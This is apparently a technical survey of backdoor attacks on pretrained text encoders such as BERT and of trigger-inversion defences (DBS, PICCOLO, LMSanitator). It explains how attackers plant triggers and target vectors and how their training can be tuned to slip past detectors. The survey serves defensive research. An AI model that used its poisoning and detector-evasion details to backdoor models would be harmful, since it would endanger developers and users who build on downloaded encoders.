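# Recovering backdoor triggers and target vectors from pretrained text encoders without labels

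## Backdoors in text encoders and what a scan has to work with

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model. The model works normally until its input contains a secret word or phrase, called the trigger, and then it gives an output the attacker chose. In language processing, attackers usually put the backdoor in a finished classifier, such as a spam filter that passes any message containing the trigger. They can also put it in a pretrained text encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, which turns text into vectors (ordered lists of numbers) and has no task of its own. Developers add a small output layer to an encoder and train the result for their task. Training an encoder from scratch is expensive, so many developers download one from a public repository such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model.

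An attacker who poisons an encoder does not know which labels a later classifier will use. The attacker therefore trains the encoder to output a fixed vector, the target vector, when the input contains the trigger, and relies on the classifier's training to attach some label to that vector. This is a task-agnostic backdoor, and any classifier built on the encoder can inherit it.

Trigger inversion, which recovers a trigger from a model by optimising the input, is well developed for text classifiers. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces one such method, DBS, and PICCOLO is another. Both optimise the input towards a label, but a bare encoder has no labels. A label-free scan also has no downstream classifier to use, although it still needs some clean text. It can search over tokens for the trigger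 or, as *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) does, over outputs for the implanted vector.

### From a sentence to vectors

BERT's tokenizer splits the sentence "The film was slow." into five tokens, the four words and the full stop, then adds a classification token, CLS, at the front and a separator, SEP, at the end. Each of the seven tokens is an entry in a fixed vocabulary of 30,522, and each entry has its own row in the embedding table. In the base version of BERT, a row holds 768 numbers. A gradient (how a loss responds to small changes in some numbers) can be traced back through the network to the row for "slow", but not through the choice of that row, because the choice is a table lookup and the vocabulary has nothing halfway between "slow" and its neighbours.

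The seven rows then pass through twelve layers, each of which mixes information between positions. The output is seven vectors of 768 numbers, one per token. The vector at the CLS position draws on the whole sentence, and a sentiment classifier usually uses only that vector. Its output layer multiplies the CLS vector by a small matrix, adds a constant for each label and picks the label with the highest score. A system that finds names in text applies its output layer to every token's vector instead. In prompt-based classification, the developer adds a phrase such as "It was" followed by a mask token, and the encoder predicts the hidden word from the output at that position. If "bad" scores higher than "good", the review is classified as negative.

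Inserting the letters "cf", a common trigger in this literature, gives "The film was cf slow." BERT's tokenizer splits "cf" into two pieces, as Wei and colleagues note, so the encoder takes in nine tokens and outputs nine vectors. The insertion hardly changes the CLS vector in a clean encoder, but in a backdoored one it shifts the CLS vector to nearly the same target vector whether the review was positive or negative.

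### How the attacker trains the backdoor

An attacker can start from a clean encoder in a repository, continue its training on text with and without triggers, and upload the result under a plausible name. *UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model posted under "fasebook/bart" to pass for "facebook/bart". The poisoning takes little compute. Wei and colleagues poisoned a RoBERTa-base encoder in under 25 minutes on a single RTX 3090 graphics card.

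The main attacks share one training objective, which Wei and colleagues set out in general form and which Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, restate with the individual triggers written out. With both notations combined, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_e\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,i}\,\mathcal{L}_e\big(f(x\oplus t_i;\theta),\,v_i\big)\;+\;\lambda_u\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}_u\big(f(x;\theta)\big)$$

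Here θ stands for the encoder's weights, x for a clean sentence, and x ⊕ t_i for that sentence with trigger t_i inserted. The encoder's output is given by f, and v_i is the target vector for trigger t_i. The effectiveness loss, 𝓛_e, shrinks as the triggered output approaches v_i. The utility loss, 𝓛_u, keeps the encoder working normally on clean text, and the two λ weights balance the two losses.

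The POR ("predefined output representation") attack shows the steps most clearly. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) make two copies of a clean BERT and freeze one as a reference. On clean text, they train the other copy to reproduce all of the reference's output vectors, measuring the gap by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. On triggered text, they pull only the CLS output towards the target vector and hold every other token's output near the reference. In "The film was cf slow.", this moves only one of the nine output vectors. They point out that without the clean-text term, the CLS output for clean sentences would also turn into the target vector.

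NeuBA, a "neuron-level" backdoor attack, and BToP, from *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), also recur in the defence literature.

| Attack | Output attacked | Effectiveness loss | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR | CLS (ordinary tokens in the name-finding variant) | Mean squared error | Mean squared error against a frozen clean copy |
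| NeuBA | CLS | Mean squared error | Masked-word prediction |
| BToP | Mask token | Euclidean distance | Masked-word prediction |

Masked-word prediction, used as a utility loss, preserves the encoder's ability to guess hidden words, but it does not directly keep the CLS output close to its original value the way POR's frozen copy does. Wei and colleagues found that NeuBA noticeably reduced the accuracy of downstream classifiers on some tasks, and they suspect that some clean sentences also trigger its backdoors. A weakly constrained CLS output would be consistent with that suspicion, though they did not test this. BToP uses the same utility loss with less risk of this problem, because it attacks the output that masked-word prediction trains.

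BToP also has the most striking success rate. Xu and colleagues planted six triggers in RoBERTa-large by training it for one pass over 30,000 sentences, then used the model in prompt-based classifiers for six datasets. The attack changed 99.5% of correct predictions on average. They counted a success if any of the six triggers changed the prediction, so this is the success rate for the whole set rather than for a typical trigger.

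Cosine similarity shows more directly what the training does to the encoder. It measures the angle between two vectors, with 1 meaning the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues compared a clean BERT with a backdoored one. The similarity between clean and triggered text was 0.97 in the clean model and 0.08 in the backdoored model. The similarity among triggered sentences rose from 0.65 to 0.99. Clean sentences were about as similar to each other in both models (0.64 and 0.69), so a developer who tests only on ordinary text would notice little wrong.

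### Why one encoder carries several target vectors

The attacker chooses a target vector before the developer has built the classifier. The label that vector receives depends on the developer's output layer, which starts from random weights and is trained on data the attacker has never seen, so the attacker does not know the label in advance. A spammer, for example, gains nothing if the classifier labels the target vector "spam". Attackers therefore plant several triggers, each with its own target vector, and hope that the set covers every label.

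The design of the target vectors starts from a task with two labels, where a linear output layer with matrix W and constants b gives a target vector v the scores Wv + b. To hit the other label, the attacker wants a vector with the opposite scores but has no access to W or b. Shen and colleagues argue that the best available choice is −v, which has scores −Wv + b. For tasks with more labels, the POR paper extends this idea with two schemes that divide the output vector into equal blocks and fill each block with all +1 or all −1. POR-1 starts with −1 everywhere and switches one block at a time to +1, so n blocks yield n + 1 vectors. POR-2 uses every combination of signs, so m blocks yield 2^m vectors.

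Four blocks make a convenient example. In BERT-base each block holds 192 of the 768 numbers. Because the blocks are equal in length, the cosine between two patterns is the number of blocks on which they agree minus the number on which they differ, divided by four. Xu and colleagues use the six patterns with two positive and two negative blocks. Three of them are

- A = (−1, −1, +1, +1)
- B = (−1, +1, −1, +1)
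- C = (−1, +1, +1, −1)

and the others are −A, −B and −C. For A and B the block-by-block products are +1, −1, −1 and +1, so

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{1-1-1+1}{4}=0,\qquad \cos(A,-A)=\frac{-1-1-1-1}{4}=-1$$

A and C also give 0, as do B and C. Of the fifteen pairs among the six vectors, twelve are orthogonal (at right angles) and three are opposite, which is how Xu and colleagues describe their set.

Wei and colleagues also build six target vectors from four blocks and call all six orthogonal, but at most four such vectors can be mutually orthogonal. Each vector consists of four numbers, each repeated 192 times, so the inner product of two vectors is 192 times the inner product of their four-number patterns. The vectors are therefore orthogonal exactly when their patterns are, and four-dimensional space has room for at most four mutually orthogonal directions. A, B and C together with (+1, +1, +1,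 +1) reach that limit. Their six vectors may well be the same as BToP's. The mistake does not affect their experiments, but a defender should not rely on the claim, because a scan that found A and then searched only directions orthogonal to it would never find −A.

The same arithmetic shows how far the original POR vectors are from orthogonal. In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues used three blocks for POR-2, which gives eight vectors. A sum of three ±1 terms cannot be zero, so no two of these vectors are orthogonal, and their cosines are 1/3, −1/3 and −1. For POR-1 they used eight blocks and nine vectors, and consecutive vectors have a cosine of 0.75.

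That crowding probably explains part of the gap between the two schemes. Over ten rounds of poisoning and fine-tuning, POR-2 reached on average 95% of the labels in AGNews, a news-topic task with four classes, while POR-1 reached 75%. On a nine-class YouTube dataset the figures were 67.8% and 45.6%, although POR-1 had one more trigger. Doubling the number of triggers raised the YouTube figures to 82% and 58%. Spacing the target vectors evenly and adding triggers both help the attacker reach more labels, but neither guarantees reaching all of them.

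Du and colleagues take this as a reason to give up hand-made patterns. Their attack, UOR, learns the target vectors during training. It treats the clean text and the text for each of n triggers as n + 1 groups and applies a contrastive loss, which draws outputs within a group together and pushes different groups apart, spreading the groups over the output space. A defender therefore can't rely on the scan that would take the least compute, checking the encoder's outputs against a list of known ±1 patterns. That scan would detect target vectors copied from a published attack but miss those learned in training.

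### What the defender knows

The defender in this setting has downloaded the encoder and holds all of its weights, so they can compute the gradient of any function of the outputs with respect to the input embeddings. This makes an optimised search possible. Clean text is also easy to obtain. Wei and colleagues used 2,000 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept them separate from the sentences used in the attack.

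The defender doesn't know the triggers, the target vectors, or how many there are. They also have none of the attacker's poisoned text. There may be no downstream task yet, and therefore no labels, because the natural time to inspect an encoder is before building anything on it.

A defender with a trusted copy of the same model could expose any single-token trigger by inserting each vocabulary token into a few sentences and comparing the two models' outputs. Defenders usually lack such a copy, although the attacker had one during training. Both Du and colleagues and the POR paper suggest that an attacker would present the poisoned encoder as a new model, adapted to a specialist field or built on the latest architecture, so there would be no clean copy to download. A related public model is a poor substitute because benign further training also changes an encoder's outputs.

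### What a label supplies

With a classifier the defender's position is much better. Let f now stand for the whole classifier and D for a small set of clean sentences. For each label y, trigger inversion looks for the token sequence

$$\hat{t}_y=\arg\min_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(x\oplus t;\theta),\,y\big)$$

where 𝓛 is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to label y. In words: find the one insertion that makes every sentence come out as y. The scan repeats this for each label and keeps the best result. Since t is a sequence of discrete tokens, DBS and PICCOLO need a relaxation, which replaces the choice of token by continuous values that gradients can change.

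The label gives the search a direction, because the optimiser can use the gradient of the loss to find changes that bring the sentences closer to y, even when the candidate is still far from the trigger. The label also gives a test of success. The defender needs this test because minimisation returns a candidate for every label, even on clean models, and most of these candidates are not real triggers. The loss has a known minimum against which to judge them. If the classifier assigns y a probability of 0.99 on triggered text, the loss is about 0.01, and if it finds two labels equally likely, the loss is 0.69. Shen and colleagues, in the DBS paper, assume that a real backdoor brings the loss far below what is possible on a clean model, and they flag a model when its lowest loss falls under a threshold learned from example models.

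They also suggest applying the same method to encoders by training a classifier on the suspect encoder and scanning that classifier. This requires labelled data and a choice of task, and Wei and colleagues report that both DBS and PICCOLO have trouble converging on task-agnostic backdoors.

If the defender knew the target vector v, they could search for the trigger by replacing y with v and the cross-entropy with a distance to v. But when v is unknown, a scan can't try every possible target vector the way it can try two or four labels, because the vectors fill a continuous space of 768 dimensions.

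## How DBS and PICCOLO recover triggers from classifiers

DBS (dynamic bound-scaling) and PICCOLO can optimize a trigger toward a target label, but gradients can't pass through the embedding lookup to the trigger text. Both methods therefore replace the choice of text with weights that can change smoothly, over tokens in DBS and over whole words in PICCOLO.

### Why freely optimised embeddings match no word

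A simpler way past the lookup is to insert a free vector of 768 numbers into the sentence and optimise it. Everything after the embedding table is differentiable, so the loss falls easily. The difficulty is turning the vector back into a word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen et al., 2022) gives the example of a sentiment classifier with the trigger word "immensity". The optimised vector changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but the word nearest to it, "lankan", changed the label of only a quarter of them.

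BERT's vocabulary occupies about 30,000 points in a 768-dimensional embedding space, and training shapes the model's behaviour only at those points. Shen and colleagues argue in the DBS paper that its behaviour elsewhere is largely undefined. An unconstrained search of the space therefore finds vectors that flip labels but don't correspond to any text. It finds them in clean models too, with losses as low as in backdoored ones, so a low loss at such a vector is not evidence of a backdoor.

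### A weighted mixture of every token

DBS restricts the search to mixtures of real embeddings. If the vocabulary has p tokens and e(c_j) is the embedding of token c_j, the vector at position i of the candidate trigger is

$$v_i=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\alpha_{ij}\,e(c_j),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\lambda)}{\sum_{k=1}^{p}\exp(w_{ik}/\lambda)}$$

The optimiser changes the numbers w, which can take any value. The second formula, a softmax with temperature λ, turns them into positive shares α that add up to 1. The possible mixtures form the convex hull of the token embeddings, the smallest region that contains all of them and every point between them. A real token corresponds to a one-hot vector, with a share of 1 for one entry and 0 for the rest.

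Shen and colleagues search for the tokens at ten trigger positions at once, which requires optimising 305,220 weights for BERT. An earlier method, ASCC, used the same relaxation to find misleading synonyms, but considered only about ten substitutes per word. DBS searches the whole vocabulary because any token might be the trigger.

The hull rules out most of the space but still contains infinitely many mixtures that are not tokens. At the default temperature of 1, the search tends to end on a blend with small shares for many tokens, which has a low loss but gives the defender no word to report. Lowering the temperature forces a choice. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "film", "slow" and "tale", with weights 2, 1 and 0:

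$$\lambda=2:\quad \frac{(e^{1},\,e^{0.5},\,e^{0})}{5.37}=(0.506,\;0.307,\;0.186)$$

$$\lambda=0.25:\quad \frac{(e^{8},\,e^{4},\,e^{0})}{3036.6}=(0.982,\;0.018,\;0.0003)$$

Both lines use the same weights. These produce a blend that is about half "film" at the high temperature and nearly pure "film" at the low one.

Starting at a low temperature avoids the blends but makes the search much harder. When the weight of "film" changes slightly, its share α changes at the rate α(1 − α)/λ. At λ = 2 this rate is 0.125. At λ = 0.125 the share is 0.9997 and the rate is 0.0027, nearly fifty times smaller. A token that takes an early lead therefore tends to keep it, even if it is the wrong one. Shen and colleagues plotted the loss of a real backdoored model at a low temperature and found many steep peaks. Most of the points where a search can get stuck are valid tokens that don't flip the label.

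### Cooling and reheating

DBS starts hot and cools only while the search is going well. For each label it repeats these steps:

1. Run the optimiser for a fixed number of passes over the clean sentences at the current temperature.
2. Compare the loss with a preset bound.
3. If the loss is below the bound, divide the temperature by 2 and continue from the current weights.
4. If it is not, multiply the temperature by 5, up to a cap of 2, and add random noise to the weights.
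5. Save the candidate if every position has settled on a single token and the loss is below the bound.

The search ends after 200 passes. Suppose it begins at the cap of 2. Three successes bring the temperature to 0.25, where each position is almost a single token. If those tokens are wrong, the loss rises above the bound, and the next check raises the temperature to 1.25 and scatters the weights. Another failure returns it to the cap. One failure undoes slightly more than two successes, so a search that keeps failing soon goes back to the smooth landscape. (In their prose Shen and colleagues describe trying noise first and reheating only if that fails, but their published algorithm does both together.)

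This procedure relies on the true trigger having a very small loss at every temperature. This is a reasonable assumption, because the attacker has trained the model to have a low loss on the real trigger, and temperature changes how the weights translate into a mixture but not the loss of a given mixture. As the temperature falls, the region of low loss should shrink while still containing the trigger. A high loss then means that the search has settled in the wrong place, which an optimiser usually cannot detect. Shen and colleagues go further and call the trigger a global optimum at every temperature, but this does not follow from the training, because another token or a blend could have a lower loss.

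DBS takes the label with the lowest loss as the attacker's target, and flags the model if that loss is below a threshold. The threshold relies on a second assumption, that a backdoor brings the loss far below the loss for any benign model.

### What DBS achieved in 2022

Shen and colleagues tested DBS on about 1,550 classifiers from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Roughly half had backdoors. Each scan used 20 clean sentences (20 per class, according to the appendix) and ran on one Quadro RTX 6000 graphics card. Accuracy here is the share of all models, backdoored and benign, that the scan classified correctly.

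| Task and TrojAI round | Accuracy, training set | Accuracy, test set | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis, round 6 | 0.958 | 0.954 | 200–202 |
| Name finding, round 7 | 0.917 | 0.916 | 580–599 |
| Question answering, round 8 | 0.975 | 0.905 | 530–532 |

The strongest alternative was UAT, which swaps whole tokens using a gradient estimate. It scored 0.854, 0.897 and 0.783 on the three test sets, so DBS led clearly on two tasks and narrowly on name finding. The test-set figures are safer to use because Shen and colleagues set each task's threshold on a quarter of the training-set models. For sentiment analysis, they also used a benign model during the search to keep out words that carry sentiment of their own, but a defender with a single suspect model may not have a benign one.

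An ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, shows what the temperature schedule contributes. It covered 20 backdoored and 20 benign models per task, and the published precision and recall figures translate into these counts:

| Version of DBS | Sentiment: found / false alarms | Name finding: found / false alarms | Question answering: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No temperature scaling | 19 / 15 | 18 / 13 | 18 / 14 |
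| Cooling without backtracking | 16 / 0 | 15 / 1 | 14 / 0 |
| Full method | 19 / 0 | 18 / 1 | 17 / 0 |

(The paper labels two of the columns "QA"; the first is presumably sentiment analysis.) Without temperature scaling, the search finds low-loss blends of tokens in most benign models and raises false alarms. If the temperature can only fall, the search settles on the wrong tokens and misses real backdoors. The full method avoids most errors of both kinds, although 20 models per cell is a small sample.

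Shen and colleagues also tested an attack designed to evade their detection threshold. They changed the attacker's training so that it no longer rewarded reducing the loss on triggered text below a floor. With a floor of 0.5, detection accuracy fell from 0.90–0.95 to 0.80–0.85, and the trigger still worked on 79–85% of inputs. With a floor of 1, accuracy fell to 0.55–0.65, but the trigger worked only about half the time. In a two-label classifier, a sentence changes label only when the target label's probability passes one half, which means a loss below 0.69. An attacker who holds the loss at 1 therefore gives up many successful flips.

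DBS had mixed results against three stealthier attacks. With a loss threshold of 0.3, its accuracy was 0.95 on triggers made of sentence structures and 1.00 on triggers made of synonym substitutions. On SOS, an attack that works only when every word of a phrase is present, it needed a threshold of 1 to reach 0.875. Shen and colleagues appear to have chosen these thresholds after seeing the losses, so a defender who had to fix one in advance would probably do worse.

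These figures don't measure how often DBS recovered the attacker's actual words. The closest evidence is that when Shen and colleagues retrained 60 backdoored models to ignore the recovered triggers, the real triggers' success rate fell from at least 96% to at most 9%. The recovered triggers were therefore close enough to the real ones to be useful for repairing the models, even if the words were different.

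### PICCOLO's word-level encoding

A relaxation over tokens can fail when a trigger word spans several of them. "Immensity" consists of "im", "men" and "sity". Liu and colleagues searched for it with GBDA, which optimises a separate mixture for each token position, so nothing in the search linked "im" in one position to "men" in the next. GBDA gave high weight to the same three tokens in all three positions, "im", "van" and "duty", which do not form a word. No combination of the top candidates changed more than 70% of labels, whereas the real trigger changed all of them.

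PICCOLO supplies that link by giving each unknown word a vector x with one entry for each of 7,000 common words. Two matrix multiplications then replace the lookup:

$$e = x\,M_{\text{w2t}}\,M_{\text{t2e}}$$

The first matrix converts words to tokens, and the second converts tokens to embeddings. The longest word in the list has seven tokens, so the first matrix gives every word seven slots and fills the unused ones at the front with a padding token. "Way" takes six padding tokens and then "way", while "immensity" takes four and then "im", "men" and "sity". If x gives "immensity" a weight of 0.6 and "way" a weight of 0.4, the last slot holds 0.6 of "sity" and 0.4 of "way". The fifth and sixth slots hold 0.6 of "im" and 0.6 of "men" respectively, each with 0.4 of padding. Increasing the weight of "immensity" raises the weights of all three pieces together. For a known word, x has a single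 1 and the multiplications return exactly the embeddings the lookup would, so the model behaves as before, provided that the padding has no effect.

PICCOLO also constrains its weights differently from DBS. It keeps each weight x between 0 and 1 by setting x = (tanh(z) + 1)/2, where z is the number the optimiser changes, and rescales the weights to add up to 1 only once every 30 passes. Liu and colleagues found that rescaling on every pass stopped the real trigger words from gaining more weight than other words. Between rescalings the sum can exceed 1, so the candidate may leave the convex hull.

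The main term in PICCOLO's loss is cross-entropy towards the target label. A second term favours embeddings that affect the outputs the classifier relies on, a third discourages large weights on more than a couple of words, and an optional fourth penalises words that also fool a benign model. PICCOLO optimises two word vectors for 100 passes with the vectors placed at the start of the sentences, and again with them at the end.

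### Judging a model from part of a trigger

PICCOLO tests individual words and pairs rather than recovering a whole phrase. It takes the 10 most likely words from each vector (20 for GPT models) and tests them singly and in pairs. If any word or pair changes more than 90% of the labels, it classifies the model as backdoored.

Long triggers often fail this test. One TrojAI model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", and no single word or pair from it worked reliably. The three words "discern", "belief" and "commentator" did, but "commentator" ranked only 330th in the recovered vector. Trying every three-word combination of the top 330 words would be very slow.

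For such cases PICCOLO has a word discriminativity test, which measures whether the classifier pays unusual attention to a likely word w. It has three steps:

1. Insert w into half of a set of sentences and train a linear classifier to detect its presence from the CLS vector. The weights θ of this classifier describe how the encoder represents w.
2. For each number in the CLS vector, vary it across its normal range and record how far this moves the gap between the target label's score and the original label's. The averages form an importance vector I for the target label.
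3. Multiply θ and I entry by entry and add up the results. If the sum exceeds 170, declare the model backdoored.

The method assumes that poisoning teaches the classifier to use the same signal that reveals a trigger word's presence. That signal is easy to find even in a clean encoder. Liu and colleagues tested 500 random words and could tell from BERT's CLS vector whether each word was in the sentence, with an average accuracy above 90%. A model is suspicious if its output layer depends heavily on the signal. In the example above, "belief" scored 193, while the most likely word on a benign model, "ignite", scored at most 119. The cut-off of 170 was chosen empirically.

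The second step reads the scores of an output layer, so the test cannot run on a bare encoder.

### What PICCOLO achieved in 2022

Liu and colleagues assembled 3,839 models, 1,932 of them backdoored, covering seven architectures and 17 kinds of attack. On the test sets of TrojAI rounds 5 to 7, PICCOLO's accuracy ranged from 0.854 to 0.927 across rounds and architectures. GBDA's accuracy ranged from 0.646 to 0.764 on the two rounds where they could run it. PICCOLO placed first in rounds 6 and 7 of the competition. Scanning a transformer model took it 279 to 537 seconds.

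Recall, meaning here the share of backdoored models that PICCOLO flagged, fell as triggers became longer.

| Trigger | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Word | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Phrase or sentence | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The round 5 triggers were meaningful phrases and sentences, some more than 30 words long, and PICCOLO missed most of the models that shared one 31-word trigger. The round 6 triggers were random words strung together, which seems to make individual words easier to find.

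Unlike Shen and colleagues' DBS paper, the PICCOLO paper also reports whether the search found the attacker's words. For 10 of 12 backdoored DistilBERT models, at least one real trigger word ranked among the top ten candidates. For 10 of 12 GPT models, at least one ranked in the top twenty. This is good evidence of partial recovery, but it counts only the highest-ranked word of each trigger.

Removing the discriminativity test cut PICCOLO's overall accuracy on round 6 from 0.907 to 0.769, and the number of backdoored models it detected from 213 to 145 out of 240. Nearly a third of the detections therefore came from models where PICCOLO found no word or word pair that worked reliably as a trigger. Dropping the word-level encoding reduced accuracy to 0.819, and replacing the tanh weights and delayed rescaling with a softmax reduced it to 0.776.

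PICCOLO's most obvious limit is its word list. When Liu and colleagues chose triggers from outside the 7,000 words, PICCOLO detected only 53% to 58% of the backdoored models. With a list that included the triggers, detection returned to between 83% and 87%, but their graphics card ran out of memory beyond 21,000 words. This limit is serious for encoders because their attackers prefer rare strings such as "cf", which are unlikely to appear in a list of common words.

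### Later tests on classifiers

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), IARPA's final report on the TrojAI programme, calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, though a computationally intensive one. It also reports that models can develop exploitable shortcuts without any attacker, which makes it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

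Such shortcuts are evidence against DBS's second assumption. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded a sentiment classifier that nobody had poisoned and found that inserting the word "tomatoes" flipped its predictions on 90% of test reviews, which is PICCOLO's cut-off for declaring a backdoor. A low loss or a high flip rate therefore shows that a model has an exploitable weakness, but not that anyone planted it.

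The first assumption has a counterexample too. *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a TrojAI model whose trigger was "tale", but another word, "marven", pushed the output more strongly towards the target label. A perfect search for the strongest word would therefore have returned the wrong one. The paper's method also penalizes unnatural text, which moved the search towards "tale".

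Xie and colleagues mostly confirm the earlier detection results. Their method reached 0.942 accuracy on the round 6 test set, and the margin they report puts the better of DBS and PICCOLO at about 0.92. Their findings on the losses and the recovered words are much less favourable. When they compared one benign model with one backdoored model, the losses from PICCOLO's search barely differed between the two, and those from DBS differed slightly. DBS often returned tokens near the real trigger instead of the trigger itself. PICCOLO was more precise because it searches over words, but every method they tested, including their own, had limited accuracy at reconstructing triggers.

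The attacker's training settings can also greatly affect detection. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) first ran both methods on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI round 9. PICCOLO correctly classified 96% of the clean models and 81% of the backdoored ones. For DBS, the figures were 83% and 69%. The researchers then trained their own backdoored RoBERTa classifiers on two datasets with three kinds of trigger. On one of them, SST-2 (short film reviews), PICCOLO detected almost none of the backdoored models, even with ordinary training settings.

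Yan and colleagues then varied how intensively the attacker trained the model. Conservative training used little poisoned data and a low learning rate, and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time. Aggressive training used a high learning rate and ran for 200 epochs. Each made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered DBS, PICCOLO and a third detector that inspects a model's weights. PICCOLO was more vulnerable to conservative training, and DBS was more vulnerable to aggressive training.

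Their plots of the loss around one trigger suggest why. After conservative training, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with about 0.6 after ordinary training, so a scan could find the trigger and still reject it. In a two-label task, a sentence that the trigger flips has a loss below 0.69, so a minority of resistant sentences probably accounts for most of the 5.0 average. After aggressive training, the loss was low at the trigger but almost flat around it, so the search had no slope to follow. The attacker gives up little by making either change and doesn't need to know how the detector works.

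DBS and PICCOLO have their weakest results in the most recent comparison, which uses larger models. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Flan-T5 and Qwen3 as classifiers on SST-2 and a seven-topic Yahoo dataset. They used two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and "mb", and poisoned the data with and without changing its labels. The table gives results at the higher of their poisoning rates. Each range covers the four combinations of trigger and poisoning method, with ten backdoored models per combination. A detection counts only if the scan also identifies the target label.

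| Model and dataset | DBS: found out of 10 | DBS: false alarms out of 10 | PICCOLO: found out of 10 | PICCOLO: false alarms out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small, SST-2 | 2–5 | 7 | 5–9 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-large, SST-2 | 7–9 | 8 | 2–10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, SST-2 | 0–7 | 10 | 8–10 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, SST-2 | 1–7 | 4 | 5–7 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-small, Yahoo | 2–6 | 6 | 1–10 | 2 |
| Flan-T5-large, Yahoo | 1–5 | 1 | 1–4 | 0 |
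| Qwen3-0.6B, Yahoo | 1–2 | 9 | 0–5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Yahoo | 2–5 | 9 | 0–1 | 0 |

DBS flagged most of the clean models in six of the eight settings, so its detections there are weak evidence of a backdoor. PICCOLO did well on the two-label task and rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed most backdoors on the seven-label task. Its SST-2 results are far better than those Yan and colleagues reported for the same dataset, another sign that results depend heavily on the model and how the attacker trains it.

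Recovering the trigger was harder still. Li and colleagues counted how many of the trigger's tokens appeared in each method's answer. "Tell me seriously" has three tokens, so there were 30 to find across ten models. In seven pairings of model and dataset, PICCOLO never found more than 6 of the 30, and DBS never found more than 3. DBS found "mb" in at most three models out of ten. PICCOLO scored 0 out of 10 on "mb" in one table, but the appendix explains that "mb" was not in its word list, so that score does not measure its search. PICCOLO still flagged all ten Qwen3-0.6B models poisoned with "mb" on SST-2 at the higher poisoning rate, so it can evidently detect a backdoor without recovering the trigger.

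These comparisons warrant caution because Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had to adapt DBS and PICCOLO to models that neither method's designers had used. They gave DBS more passes than usual and shortened PICCOLO's candidate triggers. PICCOLO's designers had also never claimed that it could recover a complete trigger phrase. Still, tuning alone seems unlikely to explain such low recovery rates.

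Part of the problem is that words ordinarily associated with the target label can outrank the trigger. In a Flan-T5-small model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", Li and colleagues ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly they pushed film reviews towards "positive". Words such as "Effective" and "adept" came first because they sound positive, and "seriously" came 830th. Their method penalises candidates that move the model's internal features in the direction that separates ordinary positive reviews from negative ones. With this penalty, "seriously" rose to second place.

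The full search recovered between 22 and 30 of the 30 tokens in the same seven pairings, but on Qwen3-0.6B it took 1,400 minutes per model on an A100 graphics card, compared with 60 for PICCOLO and 8 for DBS. It also failed to detect any of the ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", whose words push in exactly the direction the penalty rules out. Computing the penalty requires labelled examples of every class.

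## Writing a search objective without labels

Shen and colleagues suggest that DBS and PICCOLO could scan an encoder through a classifier trained on it, although they only tested backdoors in finished classifiers. When Wei and colleagues tried scanning encoders this way with PICCOLO, it recovered no triggers. The alternative is to compute the objective from the encoder's outputs alone, which has already worked on image encoders.

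### Training a classifier first

Wei and colleagues used POR to plant six backdoors in each of twelve encoders, the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT, ERNIE and XLNet. On each encoder they trained a small classifier for AG News, a four-class news task, and ran PICCOLO five times towards each class. Eight of the 240 runs converged, on five of the encoders, and none found a planted trigger. Those eight produced adversarial inputs, which push texts towards the chosen label but are unrelated to the attack. With the same 20 runs per encoder, LMSanitator found at least one real target vector in every encoder, and apparently 33 of the 72 in total. Its task was easier, since it recovers the vector without the trigger's words.

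Wei and colleagues blame the shape of the loss. They plotted PICCOLO's loss around the correct trigger in a backdoored classifier and in an encoder with a POR backdoor. The loss rose much more sharply with distance from the trigger in the encoder, leaving a small basin surrounded by peaks. A search from a random start is unlikely to land there. They add that PICCOLO's word-encoding matrices make the network deeper and therefore harder to optimise.

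The test covers only one attack and one task, so it is narrower than its result suggests. Wei and colleagues removed PICCOLO's word discriminativity test because it assumes that the backdoor is in the classifier's output layer. Nearly a third of PICCOLO's detections in TrojAI round 6 had depended on that test. They also didn't run DBS, arguing that it differs from PICCOLO only in how it filters out local optima. This understates the difference, because DBS searches tokens instead of a word list and reheats to escape wrong answers.

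PICCOLO's word list may matter most. Wei and colleagues' standard triggers are "cf", "mn", "tq", "qt", "mm" and "pt", rare strings like "mb", which was missing from PICCOLO's list in Li and colleagues' tests. If Wei and colleagues used their standard triggers and PICCOLO's standard list, PICCOLO could not have returned a true trigger however smooth the loss was. Their experiment shows that the workaround failed as they ran it, but it is weak evidence that the loss surface caused the failure.

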